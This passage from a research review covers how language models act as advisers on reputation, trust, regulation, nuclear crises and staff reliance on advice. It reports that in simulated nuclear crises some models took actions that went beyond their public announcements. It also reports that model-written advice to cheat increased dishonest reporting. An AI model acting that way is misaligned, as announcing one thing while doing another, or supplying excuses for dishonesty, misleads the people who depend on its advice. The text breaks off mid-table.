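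When reputations were private, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts fell from the highest level of any model to almost zero, while under Claude 3.5 Haiku's it stayed moderate. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) notes that strict rules such as Stern-Judging fail to sustain cooperation when observers disagree.

The collapse of Stern-Judging when reputations are private is better established than the case for any particular replacement. Pires and colleagues found that only rules close to Image Score sustained any cooperation. But Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, found stable cooperation under Simple Standing and none under Image Score. Their model has an infinite population, no random switching and higher error rates than the model Pires and colleagues used.

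### Steering verdicts by prompt

Pires and colleagues also tested whether an extra instruction could change a model's rule. They tried four instructions on four models and measured the average change in good verdicts, in percentage points:

| | What the model should consider | Helping a bad party | Refusing a bad party |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Universalisation** | What would happen to cooperation if everyone reasoned as it does | −19 | −10 |
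| **Empathising** | What it would have done in the donor's place | −8 | +6 |
| **Signalling** | Whether its verdict clearly rewards cooperation and discourages refusal | −14 | −16 |
| **Motivation** | That its verdict can affect others' choices, and that the goal is to maximise cooperation | +12 | −9 |

The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen 2.5 7B's judgements never changed by more than 7 points. Universalisation hardly affected how Qwen or Phi-4 judged someone who helped a bad party, but it made Llama 3.1 8B condemn almost everyone. Llama's approval of helping a *good* party fell from 85% to 2%.

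Signalling and motivation had the most consistent effects. Motivation, an instruction to maximise cooperation, moved the models towards Image Score. The shift was clearest in Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose approval of refusing to cooperate with a party with a bad reputation fell from 70% to 44%. Image Score does well when reputations are private but poorly when they are public, and the instruction did not mention either setting. A regulator that publishes its ratings and tells its adviser to maximise cooperation could therefore end up reducing cooperation.

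All four instructions describe a goal or a way of thinking rather than state a rule. An institution could instead state the rule that refusing to share information with a firm that withholds its own does not count against the refuser. This seems more likely to work, but the experiment did not test it.

### Newer models and larger groups

All 21 models are now old, and the study was still a preprint in April 2026, when Wei, Wang and colleagues cited it in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*. They tested two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a three-player game. Each player can contribute to a common pot, which grows by a fixed factor before all three share it equally. The models learned the standing of all three players and then judged one player's choice, 50 times for each case. The prompts called the choices X and Y to avoid loaded words such as "defect".

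Without further guidance, both models approved of paying in and disapproved of refusing in nearly every case, much like Image Score. Wei and colleagues then tried two longer prompts. One summarised what the most successful rules for two-party games have in common. The other explained that the goal was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders, and that refusing can be acceptable. Both prompts made the models more willing to approve of refusing when the other two players were bad. When only one was bad, the models still approved of a good player's refusal in only a minority of runs.

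The case of a group with one bad member matters most in Wei and colleagues' theory. They find 128 combinations of rule and strategy that keep cooperation high even when it is barely profitable. In all of them, players help when everyone else is good, and a good player refuses to help if even one other player is bad. An industry group whose members share safety information has a similar problem when one member takes information without sharing any. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too forgiving, and a free rider could exploit a group that relied on their verdicts.

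An abstract game with a pot differs greatly from a story about a colleague who needs money, so these results do not show that newer models have returned to Image Score. The models' training data may also include descriptions of such games. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises this objection to another public goods experiment, whose prompt named the game.

### Supplier vetting and regulators' ratings

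Pires and colleagues' prompts don't mention firms, so applying the results to companies takes care. Suppose a bank is vetting firm A and finds that A refused to share its incident data with firm B. To judge the refusal, the adviser needs to know B's standing at the time, A's reason, and whether A had a legal duty to share. If the law required A to warn every user of the valve, a bad record on B's part would not excuse the refusal, and only A's action would count, as under Image Score. If A had no such duty, it may have been punishing B or protecting confidential data from a firm that leaks.

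Files often leave out the reason for a refusal. Okada (2020) points out in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* that a justified refusal can still damage the refuser's reputation if others do not understand its purpose. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, model agents shared written reports about one another's conduct, and replacing the reports with good or bad labels reduced the benefit. A bank would probably do better to record that A "refused B after B leaked an earlier report" than to record a lower score for A.

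A strict rule might work for a regulator that publishes its ratings, because a published rating resembles a shared reputation. The same rule could cause trouble if 50 banks each applied it to their own confidential, incomplete supplier files, which resemble private reputations. The donation game also treats all help as beneficial, but some cooperation between competitors is collusion, so a regulator should not adopt a rule merely because it produces the most cooperation in the game.

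Rating systems also need to let badly rated parties recover. In 12 of Wei and colleagues' 128 combinations, a population that starts with too few good reputations can get stuck with almost everyone in bad standing, because those with bad reputations have too few chances to improve them. The same could happen in an industry after a scandal if a firm could improve its rating only by working with well-rated partners and hardly any were left.

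### Does everyone follow one model?

Pires and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by assuming everyone consults the same model and fully adopts its verdict. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that standard models of indirect reciprocity also assume everyone uses the same rule, despite experimental evidence that people's rules vary.

If institutions used different advisers, the disagreement that private reputations cause would return. Given the same prompts, GPT-4o approved of refusing a bad party in 69% of cases and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 14%, so they disagreed in at least 55% of cases. Two banks using these models could reach opposite conclusions about firm A from identical files.

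A single public assessor would remove that disagreement, and Radzvilavicius and colleagues show that people may come to rely on one because doing so benefits them. But a single assessor was never the best arrangement in their simulations. Two were usually enough to reach the highest level of cooperation, provided the institution's strictness suited the rule used to judge behaviour. Under Stern-Judging and Simple Standing, it worked best to call a party good only if both assessors did, while under Image Score and Shunning it worked best to require only one favourable opinion. The simulated assessors make errors independently, so two copies of the same language model would probably help less.

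The assumption that people adopt the verdict is doubtful for a different reason. In three experiments, Yamamoto and colleagues asked 600 people in Japan to rate donors in the same four cases. Participants mostly approved of helping, even when the recipient was bad, and disapproved of refusing a good recipient. They rated refusing a bad recipient as neither good nor bad. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* similarly reports that such a refusal did not change the donor's reputation. An adviser limited to "good" and "bad" cannot express this view, so an institution might add "no change" as a third answer.

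People who have no firm view might be easier to influence. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. In the first, participants accepted a manager's verdict on the refusal about equally whether the manager was a human or an AI. In the second, participants saw opposing verdicts from a human and an AI, and preferred the AI's only when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. The researchers suggest that people may see a human's approval as support for revenge and an AI's as the application of a rule, but they did not test this explanation.

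These experiments measured only whether participants accepted a verdict. In Pires and colleagues' model, people must also act on the verdict by withholding help from anyone the adviser labels bad. Nobody has yet tested whether a language model's verdict changes whom people help afterwards.

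## How advice affects trust between institutions

A verdict on a firm's past conduct matters when another institution must decide whether to take a risk on that firm. A bank that shares incident data with a supplier loses if the supplier leaks it, and a regulator that accepts a company's own test results loses if the company faked them. Pires and colleagues found that an adviser's view of the record depends partly on its reputation rule, but the decision to trust also depends on what the firm will do next.

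Three things are easily confused: how much a model trusts others when it makes the choice itself, how much it advises its principal to trust them, and how the other side reacts when it learns that a model is involved. Most studies measure only the model's own trust, because researchers can run thousands of games cheaply. A model's moves in a game are only indirect evidence of what it would advise. Even sound advice can backfire if a supplier cooperates less with a bank that consults a model.

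### The trust game

Many of these studies use the trust game, which the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. A sender starts with $10 and gives some, all or none of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the gift, and the receiver decides how much of the tripled sum to return. A sender who gives *x* dollars and gets back a fraction *r* of the tripled sum ends up with 10 − *x* + 3*rx* dollars, so the sender gains money by giving only if *r* is above one-third. A receiver who cared only about money would return nothing, and a sender who expected that would give nothing.

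People return more than that. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, cite a pooled analysis of earlier experiments in which receivers returned 37.2% on average. At that rate, a sender who gives the whole $10 gets back $11.16. An adviser that predicted a 30% return would forecast $9 and advise the sender to keep the money. Because the human average is close to the break-even point, a small error can reverse the advice, as it can with beliefs about the rival in the AI race game.

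### What models expect from others

Yan and colleagues tested what models assume about receivers when the models have little evidence. They showed each model five past exchanges and asked what fraction the next receiver would return. A program generated five new exchanges from the answer, and the model saw only those in the next round. Each round passed on so little information that the starting data soon stopped mattering, and the answers settled around the model's default expectation. The researchers ran 270 chains of 30 rounds for each of 20 models.

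GPT-4.1's default answer was closest to the human data. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected receivers to return less than people do, and a few models, including Qwen2.5-72B, had two typical answers instead of one. The models were told to give only a number, so they might answer differently if they could reason through a case first.

An adviser's default expectation matters most when the file contains little evidence. In the study's mathematical model, the default counts as evidence the adviser has already seen. Suppose two advisers expect returns of 30% and 40% by default, and each default has the weight of 20 observed dollars. With an empty file, their expectations differ by 10 percentage points and they give opposite advice. Once both have seen what the receiver did with 80 dollars, their expectations differ by only 2 points.

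The researchers also varied the description of the sender and asked GPT-4.1 to predict how well receivers would repay that person. For four invented senders, the fitted predictions were 18% for one who was neither warm nor competent, 20% for one who was only competent, 35% for one who was only warm and 45% for one who was both. An adviser that predicts this way might tell a capable but unfriendly regulator to expect little cooperation from the firms it supervises, although the study included no institutions.

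Like GPT-4o in the prisoner's dilemma, a model may also make choices that conflict with its forecasts. *Social Priors* (2026) compared models after further prosocial or antisocial training. After the antisocial training, the open model OLMo gave an unfamiliar person only $1.10 on average, although giving all $10 would have been more profitable by its own forecast, which predicted a return of $13.20.

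Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, gave 19 models a standard trust questionnaire and then had them delegate tasks to simulated colleagues. The models' answers did not predict how they delegated. Qwen2.5-7B reported high trust but delegated cautiously, while Llama-2-7B reported low trust but delegated freely, largely regardless of how well the colleagues performed.

Most institutions deal with each other more than once. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4, playing people with detailed biographies, sent a median of 70% in a single game, which is similar to human play. Over repeated games, however, models repaid trust quite differently from people. A bank that has used the same supplier for ten years should therefore put little weight on results from single games.

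### Advice on loans and other risks

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, came closer to testing advice. They described a person to five models and asked each for a judgement or a quantity, such as how much to lend a business owner or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's competence, benevolence and integrity, as well as age, gender and religion. The models produced 43,200 simulated judgements across five scenarios, and 1,000 people answered the same questions.

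Models and people both distinguished high integrity from low, but the models' judgements were more extreme. When the researchers described a senior manager as having high instead of low integrity, the models' scores rose by 3.22 points on average and people's by 1.28. In the loan scenario, the correlation between integrity and the amount lent ranged from 0.25 to 0.59 for the models and was 0.11 for people, too weak to distinguish from zero. Most models also recommended lending about $5,000 more to men than to women, while such effects were weaker and less consistent among people.

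The study's design partly explains why the models' responses were more extreme than people's. Repeated runs of one model vary less than answers from 1,000 people with different ideas of a normal loan. The models also rated the person's character in the same session as they chose the loan amount, which may have inflated the link between the two. Nobody knows which loans the borrowers would have repaid, so the models' stronger response could be the better one. It is risky mainly when the party under review writes its own description, as suppliers often do.

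### Users, developers and regulators

Trust in a regulated industry involves at least three parties. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), language models played a game in which users decide whether to trust an AI product, developers decide whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. When users adopt a safe product, each party gains 4. Complying lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcing lowers the regulator's by the same amount. A regulator that catches an unsafe developer fines it 1.5, loses another 0.5 in doing so, and receives a reward, *b*, from the government.

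In one version of the game, an unsafe product is still worth 0.8 to users. The payoffs to users, developer and regulator, in that order, are then:

| Developer | Regulator | If users always trust | If users trust only a regulator that enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complies** | **Enforces** | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| **Complies** | **Is lenient** | 4, 3.5, 4 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| **Does not comply** | **Enforces** | 0.8, 2.5, 3 + *b* | 0.8, 2.5, 3 + *b* |
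| **Does not comply** | **Is lenient** | 0.8, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

If users always trust and *b* is below 1, the regulator does better by being lenient whatever the developer does. The developer then earns 4 by ignoring the rules and 3.5 by following them, so users get an unsafe product. Conditional trust, in which users check the regulator's reputation before adopting anything, removes the reward for leniency. The regulator enforces, the developer complies, and users get the full 4. But if enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator that enforces against a compliant developer loses 1, so it stops enforcing and nobody gains anything.

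GPT-4o and Mistral Large departed from the theory under different conditions. In single games without information about the regulator's reputation, theory mostly predicts trusting users, unsafe products and lenient regulators. GPT-4o, as the user, tended to withhold trust in these games unless enforcement costs were low and unsafe products still had some value. When reputations were available, it mostly trusted, complied and enforced, even at the high enforcement cost where theory predicts a collapse. Mistral Large, by contrast, chose trust and compliance at the high cost when reputations were unavailable. When they were available, it withheld trust as the user and broke or ignored the rules in the other two roles, even when enforcement costs were low and theory predicts success.

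GPT-4o came closer to the predictions of game theory when it played ten rounds. In the developer and regulator roles, it began cooperatively and became less cooperative, while in the user role it showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation dipped in the early rounds and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues describe the models overall as more pessimistic than game theory, but Mistral Large's trust at the high enforcement cost shows that this depends on the condition.

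Newer models have superseded both of these, so it no longer matters much which was more trusting. The more useful result is that they reacted in opposite ways to the same added information, so an institution cannot assume that telling its adviser about a regulator's record will move the advice in the direction theory suggests.

Distrust can also confirm itself in the game. If users refuse to adopt the product, a developer loses 0.5 by complying and a regulator loses 0.5 by enforcing, so neither has a reason to. An adviser that tells users to stay away because the rules are weak can therefore be correct partly because users follow its advice.

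### When the other side knows

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when a model acts for their partner in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In the main experiment, 2,905 participants played five two-player games for real money. In some conditions, ChatGPT could take over one player's decision, either at random or because that player chose to delegate it. The player still received the payoff, so a participant who treated ChatGPT badly reduced that player's earnings.

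People were less trusting and less cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT had made their partner's decision:

| | Human decided | ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the partner with money** | 74% | 62% |
| **Returned to a partner who had trusted them, out of 6** | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| **Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma** | 56% | 49% |
| **Cooperated in the stag hunt** | 76% | 70% |

The stag hunt is a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. ChatGPT always cooperated in it, so the 30% of players who did not cooperate with it were wrong to be cautious, and each earned 5 instead of 8. Caution was more reasonable in the trust game, because ChatGPT often trusted others but returned little when they trusted it.

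The drop disappeared when participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had decided. They then behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to delegate often. Players delegated 41% of their decisions when delegation was hidden. The rate was lower, at 38%, when it was visible, perhaps because some players foresaw the reaction. Letting players tailor ChatGPT to their own preferences did not reduce the distrust.

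The participants who were unsure still knew that delegation was possible, so their responses don't show that an institution should keep quiet about its adviser. They were like suppliers whose bank has announced that its staff may use AI, rather than suppliers who have been deceived. A general notice of that kind might avoid most of the loss, though a supplier could not learn from it whether AI was used in its own case.

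Concealment would also be harder to maintain outside a game, because institutions give one another written reasons. A separate group of 647 raters could rarely tell ChatGPT's choices from people's, but in four of the five games they did better than chance once they also saw the written justifications. The experiment did not measure how people react when they discover that a model's use was hidden from them, which could easily damage trust more than disclosure would.

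Dvorak and colleagues recommend combining disclosure with measures that give people grounds for trust, such as independent testing. Institutions could also disclose more precisely what the model did, for example by writing "An officer decided after a model summarised your file." This might provoke less distrust than the arrangement participants disliked, in which ChatGPT made the choice, but the study did not test advice that a person was free to reject.

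The games were also played only once, without contact between the players, and used a version of ChatGPT from early 2023. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people who could exchange messages with an AI partner cooperated with it at least as much as with another person, even if they exchanged messages only once. A long relationship between a bank and a supplier is more like this repeated game, so the distrust that Dvorak and colleagues measured may fade with contact.

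### Advice in disputes between states

Governments face the same problem with far more at stake and no court to enforce most promises. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models what a named state should do in 400 scenarios, such as a border dispute or a proposed trade agreement. They produced 66,473 questions by substituting different countries into the same scenarios. The benchmark measures advice directly, unlike most of the games.

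When the only choice was whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. On questions about joining, keeping and enforcing agreements, every model recommended cooperation to all five countries more than 75% of the time. The models are now old, and the scenarios have no correct answers, so these differences in advice don't show which advice was better.

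*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, tested eight newer models on nuclear policy. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers about crises, and almost all of these were threats. The average was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asked only once could not tell that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

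The same benchmark tested whether models would advise states to cooperate with arms control agreements. GLM-4.7 chose "do not cooperate" about 72% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 69%, but the only other option was "cooperate". When the researchers added "none of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under conditions. Much of the apparent distrust may therefore come from the limited options.

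Even a state that gets good advice from its own model has to worry about the other side's model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which two states sign an arms control agreement and each uses its own model to help make decisions. Inspectors can count missiles, but there is not yet a way to verify that a model will not recommend a catastrophic escalation. Each state therefore has to trust both the other government and a model it cannot inspect.

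Simulated crises show how a good reputation can mislead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, every model publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, Claude usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply when it faced defeat at a deadline. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of unfulfilled threats and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

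In Payne's 21 games, no model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind. An adviser that never suggested concessions would leave its principal unaware of options that might end a dispute. But the models were playing leaders who wanted to win, and 21 games are too few to separate the effect of a deadline from the other details of each scenario.

### When pessimistic advice is right

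A model's pessimistic predictions may be accurate rather than biased. Jensen and colleagues point out in their nuclear study that some states do threaten early nuclear use, so different advice for different states may reflect their actual strategies. The pessimistic predictions of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast in the trust game might also be accurate for some groups of people, since the human average is only slightly above break-even.

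Whether pessimism is justified depends on how much harm misplaced trust would do. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a game in which each side either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking alone, second best if there is peace, worse if both sides attack, and worst if only the other side attacks. War broke out in 65% of two-player games and 81.3% of three-player games. When two players knew that the game would last exactly ten periods unless someone attacked, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period.

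Chupilkin attributes the universal war to the standard argument that attacking is the better choice in the last period, so there is no reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the start. But this argument is weaker when an attack ends the game, because the attacker gives up all later periods of peace. Suppose that attacking alone is worth 3 per period, peace 2, mutual attack 1 and being attacked 0. Two players who kept the peace for nine periods and attacked each other in the tenth would each earn 19, while a player who attacked in the first period could earn at most 3.

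Let *q* be the probability that the other side will keep the peace until the last period, and suppose it otherwise attacks at once. Waiting is then worth 19*q* and attacking at once is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so waiting is better if *q* is above about 6%. An adviser would have to be extremely pessimistic to justify attacking at once. But if being attacked is worth −100 instead of 0, waiting is worth 19*q* − 100(1 − *q*), and it is better only if *q* is above 86%. The prompts ranked the outcomes without giving numbers, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the models were too pessimistic.

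Institutions could check whether their advisers are too pessimistic by looking at what other parties later do, but their own decisions limit what they can observe. A bank that trusts a supplier too readily finds out when the supplier leaks its data, but if it refuses to share anything, it never learns whether the supplier would have kept the secret. Bad advice to distrust can therefore go unnoticed for years. The bank could get some evidence at little risk by sharing something minor first, although a supplier's good behaviour over a small matter may not carry over to a large one.

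### Helping parties reach agreement

Models can also make agreement more likely. When Chupilkin let two players send non-binding public messages, the share of games that ended in war fell from 65% to 42.5%. Some of GPT-5's messages proposed a rule that each side announce any attack one period in advance, which would remove the fear of a surprise attack, while others announced an immediate attack.

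Messages also changed the type of war. Without them, 27 of the 80 games ended with both sides attacking at once and 25 with one side attacking a peaceful opponent. With them, 7 games ended in simultaneous attacks and 27 in one-sided attacks. Communication seems to have prevented most simultaneous attacks, but it did not reduce attacks on a peaceful side. Institutions that reach an understanding through their advisers would still need protection, such as inspections or penalties, against a partner that breaks it.

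The conditional answers in the arms control test suggest that an adviser could help governments negotiate. An adviser asked only whether to join an agreement may advise against it, but if asked which terms would make joining safe, it may suggest a proposal that the government can take to the other side. None of these experiments had a model mediate between two human parties. A model mediator would see both sides' concerns and could look for terms that neither had proposed, but both sides would have to trust it with information they were hiding from each other.

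## How staff use the advice they are given

An officer who reads a model's estimate can adopt it, ignore it or settle somewhere in between. Whether the advice helps or harms the bank therefore depends on whether the officer uses good advice and spots the mistakes in bad advice.

### Weight on advice

Suppose that an officer puts the risk of a serious breach at a supplier at 20%. The model then says 50%, and the officer settles on 41%. Researchers who study advice describe this shift with the weight on advice:

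weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The officer moved 21 points out of a possible 30, so the weight is 0.7. It would have been 0 if the officer had ignored the model and 1 if the officer had adopted its figure.

The ideal weight to give the model's advice depends on how accurate the officer and the model usually are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to err in one direction, the best weight is *s*² / (*s*² + *m*²), where *s* is the typical size of the officer's errors and *m* that of the model's. An officer who is usually off by 20 points should give a weight of 0.8 to a model that is usually off by 10, but only 0.5 to a model that is also off by 20. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) note in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* that people are generally reluctant to take advice, especially unsolicited advice. A model that puts a verdict on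 every file might therefore carry less weight than one that officers consult when they are stuck.

An institution can calculate the weight only if officers record an estimate before they see the model's. The measure also doesn't suit verdicts such as "met" or "not met", so researchers instead count how often people follow the advice. And it doesn't show whether following the advice was wise. The officer's weight is 0.7 whether the true risk was 50%, in which case the error shrank from 30 points to 9, or 20%, in which case the officer started with the right answer and ended up 21 points off.

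### Counting right and wrong advice separately

The same problem affects following rates. Suppose that two officers each review 100 verdicts of "met" or "not met", of which 90 are correct, and that each officer accepts 90:

| | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officer A** | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 100 |
| **Officer B** | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 82 |

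Both officers follow the advice 90% of the time, but only Officer A can tell good advice from bad. The bank would have made 90 right decisions by accepting every verdict unread, so Officer B's review led to fewer right decisions than no review at all.

If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only by rejecting wrong verdicts at more than nine times the rate at which they reject correct ones. If it is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. Review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as advisers improve, although it may still be worthwhile if a missed breach does far more harm than a false alarm.

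Even separate rates do not show what the advice changed, because an officer who accepts a correct verdict might have reached it unaided. To find that out, researchers need a comparison group that works without advice.

### Over-reliance, aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the payroll example, an officer makes the first kind of error by signing "met" on the model's advice although the log shows two late closures, and the second by failing to notice that the log stops in October because the model's answer did not mention it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite an earlier review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with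 automation whose accuracy varied. People may therefore check a reliable adviser less carefully on the few occasions when it is wrong.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts, reports that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Milder aversion may explain this, or judges may already have agreed with many of the assessments.

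Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands before language models came into wide use. Participants made decisions about teachers after reading a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so the experiments found no automation bias. But participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made officials more alert to it. A sycophantic adviser could worsen selective adherence by giving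 officers more advice that fits their beliefs.

Many experiments on automation bias used people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who earn more by working quickly, and gave them tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts do tasks from their own field. The bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing realistic tasks.

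Kahn and colleagues' own experiment also suggests that background matters. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Their training may be the reason, but we can't be sure, because the cadets volunteered and differ from the public in other ways.

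### Caseworkers who could not check the advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The researchers gave them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP's rules. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance, setting the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot between 53% and 100%.

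Caseworkers who worked alone answered 49% of the questions correctly. The average was 57% with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% right) and 76% with the most accurate (at least 96% right). These averages hide the damage that wrong suggestions did. For the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers, the shares of correct answers were:

| | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Correct suggestion |
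|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy questions** | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| **Medium questions** | 22% | 54% | 79% |
| **Hard questions** | 13% | 22% | 68% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points and a correct one raised it by only 10, so suggestions would help only if more than about 81% of them were correct. On hard questions, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 9 points and a correct one raised it by 45, so about 17% would be enough. The figure for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them. Still, an institution could avoid some errors by offering advice only on questions its staff find hard. The real chatbot that inspired the experiment answered 85% of the study's questions correctly, which is only slightly above the threshold for easy questions.

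The same caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. Their ratings of a chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its true accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This resembles officer B, who follows most advice but cannot tell which of it is wrong.

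The researchers had asked participants not to consult other tools, so a caseworker who doubted a suggestion could not look up the rule. In daily work, caseworkers could look it up if they had time, or stop using the chatbot altogether. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the real chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

### Law students who could

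*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested advice that reviewers could check. When a borrower in a US debt case does not respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but staff must first confirm that the creditor's documents meet a list of legal requirements. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each case. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have prevented a judgment.

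The researchers built an assistant that marks each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and supports its verdict with exact quotations, highlighted in the original file. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Only some of the students had the assistant.

The assisted students judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the unaided students, and spent 26% less time on each. They caught 17 of 18 errors in the amount the creditor claimed, while the unaided students caught 11. They also caught 9 of the 11 defects serious enough to end a case, only one more than the unaided students. The website recorded any requirement still open after ten minutes as satisfied, so the unaided students, who were slower, may have missed some defects because they ran out of time.

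The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted a few wrong verdicts on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. The assistant alone would have been right about 93% of the time, so human review added roughly one percentage point, which could be chance. This is better than officer B's result, but accuracy is still a weak argument for keeping the reviewer. A court might have other reasons, such as wanting a person to answer for the judgment.

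The students probably did better than the caseworkers at spotting errors because they had the evidence in front of them. Checking whether a quoted date falls within a legal time limit is easier than judging a bare claim about benefit rules from memory. But the experiments also differ in question difficulty, training and participants, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the quotations. The students also weren't under the pressure that court staff face.

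### Advice to cheat

The officers discussed so far wanted the right answer. An officer with a deadline to meet or a bonus at stake may prefer a convenient answer, and advice can make that answer easier to choose.

Leib and colleagues asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point was worth 50 pence, paid to a randomly chosen tenth of participants. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average 3.5. Some participants first read advice to be honest or to cheat. Other people had written half of the advice texts, and the rest came from GPT-J, an early open language model that the researchers had trained on such texts.

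Participants who received no advice reported 3.98 on average. Among those who got advice without knowing its source, the average was 4.59 after the model's advice to cheat and 4.58 after human advice to cheat. The model's advice to cheat more than doubled the average overstatement, from 0.48 to 1.09. Advice to be honest had no significant effect, whether it came from the model (4.00) or a person (3.92).

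Telling participants that an AI had written the advice made no difference either. Those who were told reported an average roll of 4.61 after reading its advice to cheat. People who read advice to cheat rated overreporting as more common and easier to justify than those who read advice to be honest. This suggests that the advice worked partly by giving people an excuse, although participants gave these ratings after reporting their rolls.

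A compliance officer who wants to approve a supplier could find a similar excuse in a model's remark that two late closures are immaterial. The experiment gives little reason to hope that labelling the advice "AI-generated" or reminding the officer to be honest would prevent this. The experiment probably overstates how often the problem arises, because the researchers deliberately produced advice to cheat and a die roll leaves no record, whereas someone could check a supplier's log.

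### Setting a goal and leaving the method to a model

An officer can also avoid making the dishonest choice personally by delegating it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, again used die rolls, with one US cent for each point reported. In their first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who delegated used one of three methods:

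| Method | What the participant did | Share who chose honest reporting |
|---|---|---|
| **No delegation** | Reported each roll | 95% |
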